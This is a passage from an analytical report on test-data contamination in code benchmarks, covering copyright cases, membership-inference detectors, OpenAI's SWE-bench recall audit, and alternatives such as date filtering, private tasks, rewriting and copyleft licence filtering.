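The next major ruling may come from New York, where a federal judge is considering a group of lawsuits against OpenAI and Microsoft. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* that in September the parties asked the judge to decide the fair-use question without a trial. On 6 November he accepted 56 briefs from outside groups. OpenAI and Microsoft argue that their models learn from books and articles without reproducing them. The publishers call the training unlicensed copying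 that produces competing products.

Both sides have substantial support. OpenAI has quoted 20 of the briefs in its favour against the New York Times, including one from the US government (Rijo, 2026). For the rights holders, the Copyright Alliance (2026) argues that training has no transformative purpose and harms an existing market for licensed training data. It also argues that the judge should not rely on *Google v. Oracle*, in which the Supreme Court found that Google's copying of part of the Java programming interface was fair use.

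The argument about market harm may be harder to make for copyleft code, which its owners usually give away. But some owners also sell it. Element, for instance, sells licences to businesses that want to avoid the AGPL's conditions, so it could argue that unlicensed training reduces its sales.

European courts have disagreed about whether a model contains copies of its training data. In November 2025, a Munich court held that OpenAI's models had reproduced song lyrics by memorising them. The same month, the High Court in London held that Stability AI's image model was not an infringing copy, because it did not store the images it was trained on. Neither case concerned code. If courts applied the Munich reasoning to software, a model that could reproduce a GPL file from memory would contain a copy of it, and anyone who released the model would be distributing that copy.

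OpenAI and Microsoft argue that they needed no permission to train on books and newspaper articles. The GPL grants some permission, so evaluators have little reason to assume that the same companies think it completely rules out training on GPL code.

### Guessing from a model's probabilities

The simplest methods of membership inference rely on perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a model finds a text:

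perplexity = exp((L₁ + L₂ + … + L_T) / T)

L_t is the model's loss on token t, and T is the number of tokens. A perplexity of 2 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

A text usually has lower perplexity if the model has seen it, but ordinary or repetitive code has low perplexity too. Kotti and colleagues found that Java had low perplexity and shell scripts had high perplexity across all 18 models, and that comments raised perplexity slightly. A detector that ignores differences between languages could flag an unseen Java file and miss a shell script from the training data. Zhao and colleagues reported that DetectLeak, an earlier detector based on perplexity, was only about 40–50% accurate, no better than guessing.

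Their own method combines several clues:

1. They finetune a stand-in model on some tasks from a benchmark and leave out others.
2. They ask it to solve both groups of tasks.
3. They record whether each answer passes its tests, its perplexity and how closely it resembles the reference solution.
4. They train a classifier to tell the two groups apart, then apply it to answers from the model under investigation.

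One task is to find the first digit of a number's factorial. Before finetuning, a small DeepSeek model returned the first digit of the number itself. After finetuning on a set that included this task, it wrote a correct program with the same structure as the reference solution, but named a variable `fac` instead of `fact`. The new method detected the leak, which a check for identical text would have missed.

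The table shows the method's precision (the share of flagged tasks that had leaked) and recall (the share of leaked tasks that it flagged) in three experiments. AUC is the chance that the method gives a randomly chosen leaked task a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Model under investigation | Precision | Recall | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four small models finetuned on benchmark tasks | 0.82–0.92 | 0.83–0.89 | 0.89–0.95 |
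| StarCoder-3B finetuned on benchmark tasks | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| StarCoder-7B, with a real leak from its original training | 0.59–0.64 | 0.65–0.69 | 0.62–0.65 |

The first row gives averages over eight benchmarks, obtained with a stand-in of the same type as the model under investigation. An outsider may not know which type to use. When Zhao and colleagues used a different type, the AUC ranged from 0.72 to 0.90 for the pairs they tabulated. They also warn that their simulated leaks are probably easier to detect than real ones, because finetuning gives a model more concentrated exposure to the tasks.

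The last row is the most relevant to commercial models. It covers the 108 APPS tasks that Zhou and colleagues had found in StarCoder's training data and 108 other APPS tasks. The method found about two thirds of the leaked tasks, but its precision implies that it also flagged roughly 40% of the others. Some of those other tasks may have leaked unnoticed, so the true false-alarm rate could be lower.

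At this error rate, a detector's results would be almost useless for a benchmark with few leaks. Suppose 25 of 500 tasks leaked. A detector that finds 67% of leaked tasks and wrongly flags 41% of clean ones would flag about 17 of the 25 leaked tasks and 195 of the 475 clean ones, so only about 8% of its flags would be correct. Zhao and colleagues found that detection generally got worse as the share of leaked tasks fell, but they did not test shares below 20%.

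The method also relies on a model's answer to a leaked task resembling the reference solution, so rewriting the solution before training could hide the leak. It requires the probabilities of the tokens the model generates, which some commercial services provide and others may not. The experiments used models with at most seven billion parameters, so the error rates for a current commercial model could be quite different.

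A weak detector could be more useful for checking a developer's licence policy than for checking a single task. An AUC of 0.64 corresponds to a difference of about half a standard deviation between the average scores of seen and unseen files, if both sets of scores are normally distributed with the same spread. With 200 independent files in each group, that difference would be about five times its standard error, so an evaluator could detect that a model had trained on a large set of GPL files without being able to tell which ones.

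For this test, the evaluator would need a comparison group of files that the model had certainly not seen but that resembled the GPL files in every other way. The evaluator could use new files, but these may use newer libraries or a different style, which could change the scores without any leakage. Private code has a similar problem. The evaluator could also mistake a difference in programming language or in the number of comments for evidence that the model was trained on the GPL files.

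### Asking a model to recite the answer

Writing out a specific patch is stronger evidence that a model was trained on it than a low perplexity score is. In its February 2026 audit, OpenAI used GPT-5 to prompt GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 had each task's identifier, description, gold patch and tests, and 15 turns to draw out information about the task from the other model. It could change its prompts or supply the opening words of an answer.

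After each turn, a judge model assessed how much new information about the task had appeared and rated the contamination on a scale from "none" to "strong". GPT-5 could use these results to adjust its next question. Because GPT-5 had the answer and could have given it away, a second judge checked the strong cases for this. People then reviewed the examples OpenAI published.

| Model | Problem to fix | What the prompt supplied | What the model recalled |
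|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Django accepts usernames that end with a line break | Task identifier | The problem, both changed lines and their positions in the file |
| GPT-5.2 | Django queries its database when there is no username | Identifier and part of the description | The file, the function and the two added lines |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Astropy automatically converts a type of array | Identifier and the subject of the fix | The file, the function and code that the patch removed |

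The Gemini example is the most convincing. Django checked usernames with a pattern ending in `$`, which in Python also matches just before a final line break. The gold patch replaced `$` in two places with `\Z`, which matches only at the very end of the text. Gemini reproduced both changes and the correct line numbers. It could not have worked these out from the task identifier, which contains only the project's name and a number.

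The other examples are less clear. OpenAI states that GPT-5.2 produced the exact gold patch, but the model put the new lines in the wrong place. The real patch first looks for the username under another name, such as an email field, and stops only if it finds nothing. GPT-5.2's version stops before looking, which would break logins that use another field. The model's output labelled the patch as approximate. However, it correctly reproduced a detail that the prompt had not mentioned, which is that the new condition also covers a missing password.

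Claude Opus 4.5 quoted the lines that the Astropy patch deleted, along with the comment above them. Those lines were in the project before the fix, and SWE-bench gives them to any model that attempts the task. The example shows that Claude had memorised part of Astropy's source code, but it is weaker evidence that Claude had seen the fix.

OpenAI also found signs that leaked information was helping models pass. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the researchers had considered almost impossible, including the Django task whose tests require a parameter, `edit_only`, that the issue doesn't mention. A model working only from the issue would probably fail such a task, so knowing the detail in advance is an advantage. But OpenAI does not state how many of the 31 solutions depended on recall.

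The audit has no published error rate. OpenAI could have estimated how often it raises false alarms by questioning the models in the same way about fixes made after their training cutoffs, but it reports no such test. OpenAI also doesn't give the share of tasks in each contamination category. The audit probably missed some leaks too, because a model may refuse to reproduce text it has memorised, or may have benefited from training on a patch that it can't reproduce. The three models also differ in ability, and OpenAI excluded models that reason at length before answering.

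### Why SWE-bench Pro showed less leakage

OpenAI found fewer and less serious cases of contamination when it applied its system to SWE-bench Pro. No model produced a complete verbatim gold patch. This was one reason OpenAI recommended the benchmark in February 2026, before its audit found many faulty tasks.

The result is what one would expect if developers exclude copyleft code and their filters mostly work, so it is some evidence for building tests from such code. But the two benchmarks also differ in ways unrelated to licences.

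SWE-bench Verified draws on some of the best-known Python projects, including Django. People copy, teach and write about Django much more than they do most business applications, so a training corpus probably contains more copies of its code and more explanations of its fixes. The original SWE-bench also came out in 2023 and SWE-bench Pro in 2025, so the older benchmark's tasks and patches had about two more years to spread across the web.

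The length of the patches could explain much of the difference in verbatim recall. Gold patches average about 33 lines in SWE-bench and 107 in SWE-bench Pro. Suppose a model has a 97% chance of reproducing each line correctly, given the lines before it. It would complete a 33-line patch with probability

0.97³³ ≈ 0.37

and a 107-line patch with probability

0.97¹⁰⁷ ≈ 0.04

If both patches appeared equally often in the training data, the model would reproduce the longer one verbatim about one tenth as often as the shorter one. The patches in OpenAI's three examples each add or remove only two to seven lines.

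The rewritten task descriptions in SWE-bench Pro could also reduce the signs of leakage. Even if the code was in its training data, a model that had memorised the original GitHub issue might not be able to reproduce the new version.

Evaluators could isolate the effect of the licence by comparing projects within one benchmark, such as GPL-licensed Pylint and the permissively licensed projects in SWE-bench. If developers exclude GPL code, their models should recall Pylint fixes less often than fixes of similar length from permissive projects of similar popularity and age. The comparison would be imperfect because the Pylint patches have also spread through the benchmark's own files.

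A better test would use fixes that are not yet in any benchmark, from pairs of copyleft and permissive projects matched in the same way. If models recalled fixes from both kinds of project equally often, the licence would be giving little protection. OpenAI already has a system for asking the questions, but it does not break down its published results for SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro by project or licence.

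## How do other ways of keeping test code unseen compare?

A licence filter works only if developers left copyleft code out of their training data, which evaluators usually can't confirm. Evaluators can avoid this dependence by using problems that appeared after training ended, keeping the test code private, rewriting public code, or paying people to write new tasks. Each of these methods has its own drawbacks.

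### Contest problems newer than the model

Date filtering uses only tasks published after a model's training cutoff. It assumes that the evaluator knows the cutoff and that nobody had published the answers earlier. *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) applied it to 511 problems from programming contests held on LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces between May 2023 and May 2024, and recorded each contest's date. An evaluator scores a model on the problems that came out after the model's cutoff, or after its release if the developer hasn't published a cutoff.

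Evaluators can also use the dates to look for leakage, by comparing a model's scores on problems from before and after its cutoff. DeepSeek-Base-33B passed about 60% of the LeetCode problems from May 2023 and almost none of those from September, when DeepSeek released its models. Codestral, a Mistral model, passed 36.5% of the problems from before February 2024 and 28.3% of the later ones.

Monthly scores are noisy because LeetCode supplied only about 18 problems a month, but chance is very unlikely to explain a fall from 60% to nearly zero. Harder problems don't explain it well either, because GPT-4-Turbo, Claude 3 and several other models showed no comparable drop over the same months. Scores on AtCoder problems also stayed fairly steady, which suggests that DeepSeek's training data included LeetCode problems in particular.

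For newer models the evidence is less clear. *Multi-LCB* (Ivanova, Zadorozhny and colleagues, 2026) extended LiveCodeBench to 12 programming languages and tested 24 models. The researchers report that the top ten models' scores fell in steps around their cutoffs, which they attribute to leakage. The best models' scores fell from about 80% to about 60% between 2023 and 2025. But the researchers suggest in an appendix that the problems may also have become harder. Leakage should make each model's score fall at its own cutoff, whereas harder problems should lower every model's score at the same time. A decline that all the models share therefore doesn't show how much leakage contributed.

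*InteractBench* (2026), another benchmark of contest problems, reports no sudden drop for six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. But its test could easily hide one, because each score it plots is an average over all problems from a given year onwards. Suppose a model passes 60% of the problems from each year from 2020 to 2024 and 40% of those from 2025. With the same number of problems each year, the sudden 20-point fall would look like a gradual decline, from an average of 57% for 2020 onwards to 50% for 2024 onwards and 40% for 2025 alone.

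The decline in scores after the cutoff can also depend on how the problems are worded. *Test of Time* (Zhang, Dev and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to transform LiveCodeBench problems, and the decline disappeared. The new wording may have stopped models from recognising problems they had memorised, in which case leakage may still have caused the original decline. An evaluator therefore can't take a steady score as proof that nothing leaked.

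### Fresh tasks from real projects

In *SWE-rebench*, Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025) automated the collection of repository-repair tasks so that they could keep adding new ones. They started with about 450,000 pull requests from more than 30,000 permissively licensed projects, mostly written in Python. They kept merged pull requests that resolved a single issue, included tests and changed at most 15 files, which left about 153,400 candidates.

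Getting each old project to run is the hard part. The researchers had a language model read files such as the project's README and write installation instructions, then revise them if the installation or the tests failed. This worked for at least one task in 31% of the repositories. They then checked each fix against the project's tests, as in SWE-bench. This produced 21,336 tasks, and they selected 294 of them for a benchmark. Their leaderboard marks a model's result as potentially contaminated if the result includes issues created before the model's release.

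The table compares the percentage of tasks that four models solved on SWE-bench Verified and on fresh tasks from March and April 2025.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Fresh tasks |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, March 2025 | 39.7 | 21.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | 35.2 | 21.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.1 | 11.2 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 11.3 | 9.3 |

Leakage could explain part of these gaps, but so could differences in task quality. Software developers checked the tasks in SWE-bench Verified by hand, whereas Badertdinov and colleagues used a model to label the quality of their tasks. The model's labels for whether an issue was clear were 79% accurate on a validation set, but 80% of the issues in that set had the same label, so always giving that label would have done at least as well. Some of the fresh tasks may therefore be impossible to solve from the issue alone.

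The two versions of DeepSeek-V3 make a better comparison because they attempted the same tasks. The newer version was 4.5 points ahead on SWE-bench Verified but no better on the fresh tasks. This suggests that its lead on SWE-bench Verified came from something other than general skill at repairing code, possibly leakage.

Badertdinov and colleagues also compared tasks from January 2025 with those from March and April. GPT-4.1's score fell from 31.1% to 26.7%, the only noticeable decline. Three other models' scores rose by about three or four points, so the fall could easily be due to differences between the two sets of tasks.

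### Why fresh tasks run out

A task that is new to one model may be in the next model's training data. OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 and recommended replacing it 18 months later. The tasks in SWE-rebench could enter training data sooner, because Badertdinov and colleagues released them partly to train coding agents. The tasks also come entirely from permissively licensed projects, so a licence filter wouldn't keep the original code out of a later training corpus.

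Evaluators who use only recent tasks have small samples. AI-Radar, a news site, reports that SWE-rebench's January 2026 update had 48 tasks. Claude Code running Opus 4.6 solved 52.9% of them, and the next two systems solved 51.7%, a difference of about half a task. With 48 tasks, the standard error of a score near 50% can be as large as seven points, although comparisons are more precise when the models attempt the same tasks. According to AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench Leaderboard*, the organisers later moved from small monthly updates to larger batches, and the March to May batch had 110 tasks.

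Automation can increase the supply of tasks. *SWE-rebench leaderboard* (Andriushchenko, 2026) lists 860 curated Python tasks, grouped by month. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026) has 32,079 tasks in 20 languages, collected without manual checking. But evaluators still have to choose between a large set that includes older tasks and a small one that is new to every model they want to compare.

### Code that nobody publishes

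A web crawler can't collect a test that has never been online, whatever its licence. SWE-bench Pro's commercial set relies on this, but the method works only if everyone who handles the tasks keeps them secret. Evidence that secrecy matters comes from a mathematics study, cited in *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), in which some models' accuracy was up to 13% lower on a private set built to mirror GSM8K than on GSM8K itself.

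Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the test. OpenAI could look for broken tasks in SWE-bench Pro's public set because it could read them, but nobody outside Scale AI can do the same for the commercial tasks. Matton and colleagues object to hidden tests because users can't examine the cases where a model failed and have to trust that the tasks and grading are sound.

A private test can also leak when evaluators use it on a model that runs only on its developer's servers, because they must send the tasks there. In repository repair, an agent opens files as it works and sends their contents too, so one run can reveal much of a private codebase. The evaluators can withhold the gold patch and run the hidden tests themselves, so the developer doesn't receive the official answer. But someone at the company could later solve the tasks, or have a model solve them, and add the solutions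 to the training data. A contract can forbid this, though the evaluators would have trouble checking compliance.

TRUCE, a system from Al-Lawati and colleagues, offers two ways to reduce this risk. The owner of the test can run the developer's model, or both sides can use a secure computing environment that combines the model with the test. The first option requires developers to hand over their model's weights, which companies with closed models rarely want to do. A central evaluator can also limit how often people run the test and charge fees that small open-source projects can't afford.

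### Rewriting public code

Rewriting changes a program's names or structure but keeps its behaviour. Evaluators hope this will stop a model from using a memorised copy of the original. They can rewrite programs automatically and publish the results, so this takes much less work than collecting private code.

In *Concerned with Data Contamination?*, Cao, Zhang and Cheung tested rewriting, recent code and newly written benchmarks. They sampled 384 Python functions from each year from 2018 to 2023, hid the last statement of each, and asked eight models to supply it. An answer normally had to match the original exactly. The models date from 2023 or earlier, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for four of the models. Decorators are short labels placed above a function, and here they measured its running time and memory use.

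| Model | Code from 2021 | Code from after October 2023 | 2021 code, loops rewritten | 2021 code, decorators added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder | 29.4 | 33.9 | 34.4 | 24.7 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 38.5 | 43.2 | 41.8 | 23.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 31.8 | 37.5 | 36.9 | 29.4 |
| GitHub Copilot | 53.4 | 56.0 | 64.8 | 46.1 |

All eight models did better on code from after October 2023, which was later than all their training cutoffs, than on code from any year between 2018 and 2022. Cao, Zhang and Cheung suggest that programmers had begun writing code with AI assistants, which made new code more predictable to models. The recent functions also came only from repositories with more than 50 stars, while the older ones came from The Stack v2, which has no such requirement. Either difference could have hidden a benefit from leakage.

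The models also did better on HumanEval and CoderEval, the two benchmarks used to represent newly written data. StarCoder, for instance, scored 51.2% on HumanEval. But HumanEval had been public since July 2021, before StarCoder's cutoff, so its score there is weak evidence of how well it does on new tasks.

The surprising result for loops may come from comparing different sets of functions. The researchers replaced `for` loops with `while` loops and vice versa, which is possible only in functions that have a loop. CodeLlama's 41.8% can't be a score on 384 functions, because 160 correct answers would give 41.7% and 161 would give 41.9%. The loop scores of all eight models are consistent with a set of 122 functions. The researchers therefore seem to have compared the rewritten functions, which all contain loops, with a larger set in which most functions have none. If the last line is easier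 to guess in functions with loops, the scores would rise even if rewriting had no effect.

The scores for decorators do fit all 384 functions, and adding decorators lowered every model's score, by 1.9 to 15.9 points. But the scores could have fallen because the extra lines made the code harder for the models to process, rather than because they disrupted recall. Testing this would require adding the same decorators to code outside the models' training data and checking whether those scores fell as much.

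Cao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *CODECLEANER*, later measured how much rewriting reduces overlap. They built a tool that rewrites code in 11 ways and applied it to Python code from The Stack. In one function from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, 41% of the characters belonged to long passages that also appear in The Stack. Changing names such as `current_row` to `currentRow` cut this to 21%, and swapping the branches of an `if` statement cut it to zero. With every applicable change, average overlap fell from 87% to 22% for single functions and from 66% to 32% for classes, which are larger units of code.

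Low overlap between training and test code doesn't prevent a model from using what it has memorised. CodeLlama scored far higher on HumanEval after training on reworded versions of its tasks that shared no long sequences with the originals. Cao and colleagues also measured the probability that four models assigned to the rewritten functions. Renaming variables lowered it for all four, but some structural changes raised it slightly for most of them. The researchers did not measure whether the models solved fewer tasks after these changes.

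Renaming can also make a task unfairly hard. Cao, Zhang and Cheung used an automatic tool that, in one function, renamed the variable `encoded` to `ciphered`, although the function had nothing to do with encryption. For a whole repository, the evaluator would have to change each name consistently in the code, tests and issue. Even then, a model might recognise the project from its documentation or overall design.

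### Writing new tasks by hand

If people write new tasks, there should be no existing solution for a model to recall, provided the writers don't unknowingly repeat a familiar problem. Matton and colleagues commissioned Less Basic Python Problems (LBPP), whose writers could take ideas from textbooks that weren't freely available online, but could not copy exercises or use a language model. Reviewers searched the web for each task and rejected about a third of the proposals because they were unoriginal, too easy or ambiguous.

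One task, which none of the models solved, is to write a function that takes a recursive function (one that calls itself) and counts how many times it runs. Because LBPP's tasks are deliberately hard, low scores on it can't show how much leakage raised scores on HumanEval.

Matton and colleagues estimate that a single good example can cost dozens of dollars or more. A repair task in a large project would probably cost much more than a short function, because the writer has to understand the codebase. Matton and colleagues published LBPP while acknowledging that they could not control later leakage. Like a contest problem, a published hand-written task is safest for testing models whose training cutoffs came before its release.

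### Publishing a test that models can't learn from

Al-Lawati and colleagues propose publishing tests without their text. When a language model reads a question, it stores numbers at each layer and uses them to write the answer. The evaluator would have one model read the question, then publish these numbers with the correct answer and keep the question secret. A model could produce an answer by continuing from the stored numbers, but ordinary training requires the question's text.

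Different models store different numbers, so evaluators would need to translate them from the original model to each model under test. Al-Lawati and colleagues base this step on experiments in which researchers connected parts of separate models with little loss of performance. They do not report trying the full method on a benchmark. Storage is a smaller problem, because compression could reduce the numbers for 100,000 tokens from 50 GB to 350 MB for one older model.

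The main objection is that nobody outside the evaluator's team could read the questions, so outsiders couldn't tell whether a model failed because it lacked the skill, the task was broken, or the translation had damaged the question. Al-Lawati and colleagues suggest checking the method on existing benchmarks by comparing scores on the readable and encoded versions. That would test the translation, but it wouldn't reveal a badly written question in a new benchmark.

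The protection also has limits. Researchers have reconstructed text from stored numbers of this kind, although Al-Lawati and colleagues say this is much harder with many recent models. A determined developer might not need the text, because it could train the model to make the published answer more likely given the stored numbers. The format would therefore protect better against accidental leakage than against deliberate cheating. It also suits HumanEval much better than repository repair, where an agent's actions determine what it reads next, so the evaluator can't prepare the numbers in advance.

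### Combining these methods with a licence filter

| Method | What it assumes | Can outsiders check the tasks? | How long it lasts | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence filtering | Developers exclude copyleft code and its copies | Yes | Until a corpus includes the code | Unfiltered corpora and mislabelled copies |
| Date filtering | The cutoff is known and the answer is new | Yes, once published | Until a later model's cutoff | Few tasks are recent enough |
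| Private code | Nobody reveals the tasks | No | Until someone reveals them | Exposure on developers' servers |
| Rewriting | Changes prevent recall | Yes | Until the new version leaks | The model still recognises the solution |
| Hand-written tasks | No equivalent task was public | Yes, if published | Until a later model's cutoff | High cost and accidental repetition |
| Encoded tests | The numbers are useless for training | Only indirectly | Unknown | Nobody can read the questions |

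Date filtering is the most useful addition to a licence filter, because the two methods fail for different reasons. If a copyleft fix first appeared after a model's cutoff, it can't be in the training data, even if the developer ignored licences or a mislabelled copy got past the filter. Once a newer model's cutoff passes the date of the fix, date filtering no longer protects the task, but unlike a permissively licensed task, it may still be absent from corpora that filter by licence.

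Keeping only copyleft code reduces the supply of tasks. In the repositories downloaded for The Stack, permissive licences were at least four times as common as copyleft ones. If the same ratio held for SWE-rebench, a monthly batch of 48 tasks would shrink to about 12. Evaluators would have to collect tasks over a longer period, and the oldest tasks would be more likely to have leaked into training data.

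New hand-written tasks also work well in copyleft projects. A writer could ask for a feature the project has never had, so there would be no merged fix for a model to have memorised. Rewriting existing code takes less work, and adding it to licence filtering makes it harder for a model to reproduce a copy that got past the filter. Evaluators who publish the rewritten files can keep them under the original copyleft licence. Private code gains little from a copyleft licence while it stays private, since there is no public copy for a filter to exclude.

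## What does a score on unseen code show about generalisation?

If none of the files in a coding test were in a model's training data, the model cannot have passed by recalling them, but it may have learned the answers from other files that solve the same problems. A pass is therefore stronger evidence of generalisation when the test differs more from everything the model trained on.

### Unseen files, problems and kinds of problem

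One MBPP task is to flatten a nested list, so that [1, [2, 3]] becomes [1, 2, 3]. The reference solution keeps a stack of the lists it still has to process. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* gives an example of a training document that does the same job with a function that calls itself. In simplified form, it works like this:

```python
def flatten(items):
    flat = []
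    for item in items:
        if isinstance(item, list):
            flat.extend(flatten(item))
        else:
            flat.append(item)
    return flat
```

The two programs share almost no text, so the MBPP solution is an unseen file, but the problem is not new to a model that trained on this function.

A problem is unseen if no training document contains a solution to it, although a familiar technique may solve it. Suppose the training data has many functions that flatten lists but none that multiplies each number in a nested list by its depth and adds the results. For [1, [2, 3]], the answer is 1 × 1 + 2 × 2 + 3 × 2 = 11.

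```python
def depth_sum(items, depth=1):
    total = 0
    for item in items:
        if isinstance(item, list):
            total += depth_sum(item, depth + 1)
        else:
            total += item * depth
    return total
```

The model can reuse the loop and the recursive call, but it has to work out how to keep track of the depth.

An unseen kind of problem needs a technique that the training data did not teach. Suppose the data covered only programs that do one thing at a time, and the test asks for the bug in a function that several users can run at once:

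```python
def withdraw(account, amount):
    if account.balance >= amount:
        account.balance -= amount
```

The function works if withdrawals happen one at a time. If two overlap, both can pass the check before either subtracts the money, which leaves the account overdrawn. Practice with nested lists would not help a model find this bug. Current models train on so much public code that few kinds of ordinary programming are likely to be new to them.

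A licence filter acts on files, so even a perfect one guarantees only that the test files are unseen. If a GPL project contains a function that flattens lists, thousands of permissively licensed projects probably contain one too.

### How common equivalent tasks are

*Soft Contamination* calls a training item a semantic duplicate of a test task if learning to solve the item is enough to solve the task. Training on such items is soft contamination. To find out how common semantic duplicates are, the researchers searched Olmo 3's public training data. They used a 1% random sample of the main corpus and of a smaller, high-quality corpus, and all the data from three stages of post-training.

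1. They turned every training item and test task into an embedding and measured how similar the embeddings were, using the cosine of the angle between them: cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|).
2. For each task and each of the five datasets, they took the most similar 0.1% of training items and selected 100 of these, either the closest or a random sample.
3. Google's Gemini 3 Flash judged whether each selected item was a semantic duplicate of the task. The larger Gemini 3 Pro then rechecked the items it had accepted.

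Every MBPP task had at least one semantic duplicate, and for about 90% of tasks the closest match was a duplicate. Of 468 Codeforces problems, 75.9% had a duplicate among their 100 closest matches, but only 28.4% had a duplicate as the closest match. Easier Codeforces problems were more likely to have duplicates. Standard decontamination methods, including Olmo 3's own, would together have removed only 10.9% of the duplicate pairs for Codeforces and 0.6% for MBPP.

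The researchers describe their figures as lower bounds because they searched only part of the corpus and the judge missed some duplicates. False matches work in the other direction. In a sample of 190 pairs that people had labelled, Gemini 3 Flash wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of those that were not duplicates. The recheck should have removed many such errors, but even a small error rate matters when each problem gets 100 chances to match. If the final error rate was 1% and errors were independent, a problem with no duplicates would still get at least one false match with probability

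1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

This hardly affects the MBPP result, because about 40% of the sampled MBPP pairs were duplicates. The 75.9% for Codeforces is less secure.

The researchers estimate from the 40% figure that about 4 in 10,000 training items duplicate any given MBPP task (40% of 0.1% is 0.04%). Across the 257 MBPP tasks in the search, that would be about 10% of all training items if no item matched more than one task. Many items probably match several, because the judge also accepted items that pose a more general problem than the test task.

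### What practice on equivalent tasks does to scores

The researchers then finetuned the seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on versions of half the tasks in a benchmark and tested it on both halves. For MBPP, some runs used exact copies of the tasks and others used reworded tasks with different Python solutions. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote step-by-step reasoning for the answers. The researchers used HumanEval as a control to see whether any improvement extended to another coding benchmark. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

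| Material used for finetuning | Practised half of MBPP | Other half of MBPP | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| Exact copies | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| Semantic duplicates | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |
| Similar training items that were not duplicates | – | 48.8 | 53.1 |

Exact copies mainly helped with the tasks the model had practised. Semantic duplicates helped less with those tasks but also raised the score on the other half of the tasks by seven points. In this experiment, a search for leaked tasks would have classed that half as clean.

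The paper defines shallow generalisation, a term in its title, as a gain that extends to the rest of a benchmark but not to related benchmarks. Its results on MuSR, a set of murder mysteries that test reasoning, fit this definition. Finetuning Olmo 3 on either exact copies or semantic duplicates of half the mysteries raised accuracy on both halves from 66% to between 86% and 88%. The score on a related set of detective puzzles stayed flat, but Olmo 3 does little better than chance on them, so a real improvement could easily go undetected.

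The description does not fit the coding results. Training on semantic duplicates of MBPP tasks raised the HumanEval score by almost 12 points, more than it raised the MBPP score. The model may simply have become better at short Python problems, perhaps because the reworded tasks were more varied training examples than exact copies. The evidence is also weak. If the scores in each comparison are treated as independent, the HumanEval gain is 2.2 times its standard error, and the gain on the other half of MBPP is only 1.5 times its standard error.

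In another experiment, the researchers tried to match the natural rate of duplication. They finetuned three models on 10,000 ordinary examples, then repeated the training with 500 of them replaced by semantic duplicates of 125 MuSR mysteries. Each mystery had four duplicates, matching the estimate of 4 in 10,000. After ten passes through the data, the contaminated models scored 10 to 11 points higher than the clean ones on mysteries that had no duplicates in the training set.

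For Olmo 3, part of this gap arose because the clean model's score fell from 57% to 51% between the fifth and tenth passes. The rate also came from MBPP, because the search had found no natural duplicates of MuSR. The experiment therefore shows that a modest share of equivalent tasks can raise scores on the rest of a benchmark, but does not measure how much soft contamination raises coding scores.

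### Is learning from similar problems a fault?

Training is meant to teach a model to solve new problems using what it learned from similar ones. Human programmers learn the same way, and nobody objects when they recognise a standard exercise. *Soft Contamination* discusses a stronger version of this argument, in which developers could aim to cover every common task in training. A model might then be very useful even if it generalised only shallowly.

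They accept that this is a valid aim, but argue that developers should say when they are pursuing it, because people interpreting test scores usually assume that the test and training data are separate. They also doubt that being able to fill the gaps between familiar examples is always the same as being able to handle something unfamiliar.

Whether soft contamination makes a score misleading depends on what the score is used to predict. Suppose a model passes 90% of tasks that have equivalents in its training data and 50% of those that do not. On a benchmark where 95% of tasks have equivalents, it scores 88%. At a company where only 40% of tasks have equivalents, it would pass 66%. The benchmark score is a fair guide for someone who mostly needs short standard functions, but it is too high for this company.

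*Soft Contamination* recommends reporting a score on a related control benchmark next to the main one. If a new model improves on only one of them, its progress may be narrower than the main score suggests.

### How copyleft projects may differ from the rest

A model can also score lower on a test built only from copyleft code because copyleft and permissive licences tend to be used for different kinds of software. Programmers who write a library often want other companies to build it into their products, which a permissive licence makes easier. A company that sells an application may prefer the AGPL because it discourages competitors from running a closed version. When Teleport and Element moved their main products to the AGPL, both kept some libraries under Apache 2.0. A copyleft test may therefore contain more complete applications and fewer libraries than a permissive one.

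Copyleft and permissive code could also differ in age and programming language. The Linux kernel and the GCC compiler, two of the best-known GPL projects, are decades old and consist mainly of C and C++. But two companies and two projects are only examples, and direct measurements are scarce. The Heap and the files that Kotti and colleagues tested come only from copyleft projects, so neither can be used to compare copyleft with permissive code. Deng and colleagues describe the languages and patch sizes in SWE-bench Pro but don't compare them with those of permissive projects.

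The scores depend heavily on which projects are chosen. On some repositories in the public set, every model solved fewer than 10% of tasks, while on others some models solved more than 50%. Models generally did better on Go and Python than on JavaScript and TypeScript, where results varied widely.

A benchmark's score is a weighted average,

S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

where w is the share of tasks of each kind and s is the model's success rate on that kind. Suppose a model passes 60% of Python tasks and 30% of TypeScript tasks, whatever the licence. It scores 54% on a permissive test in which 80% of the tasks are in Python, and 39% on a copyleft test in which 30% are. The difference is 15 points, although nothing leaked into the training data.

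To separate leakage from differences in the code, an evaluator could pair copyleft and permissive tasks that match in language, type of project, project age and size, popularity and patch length. Matching will never be perfect, so the evaluator should also compare tasks from before and after the model's training cutoff. Let P and C be the success rates on permissive and copyleft tasks. The quantity of interest is

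(P_before − C_before) − (P_after − C_after)

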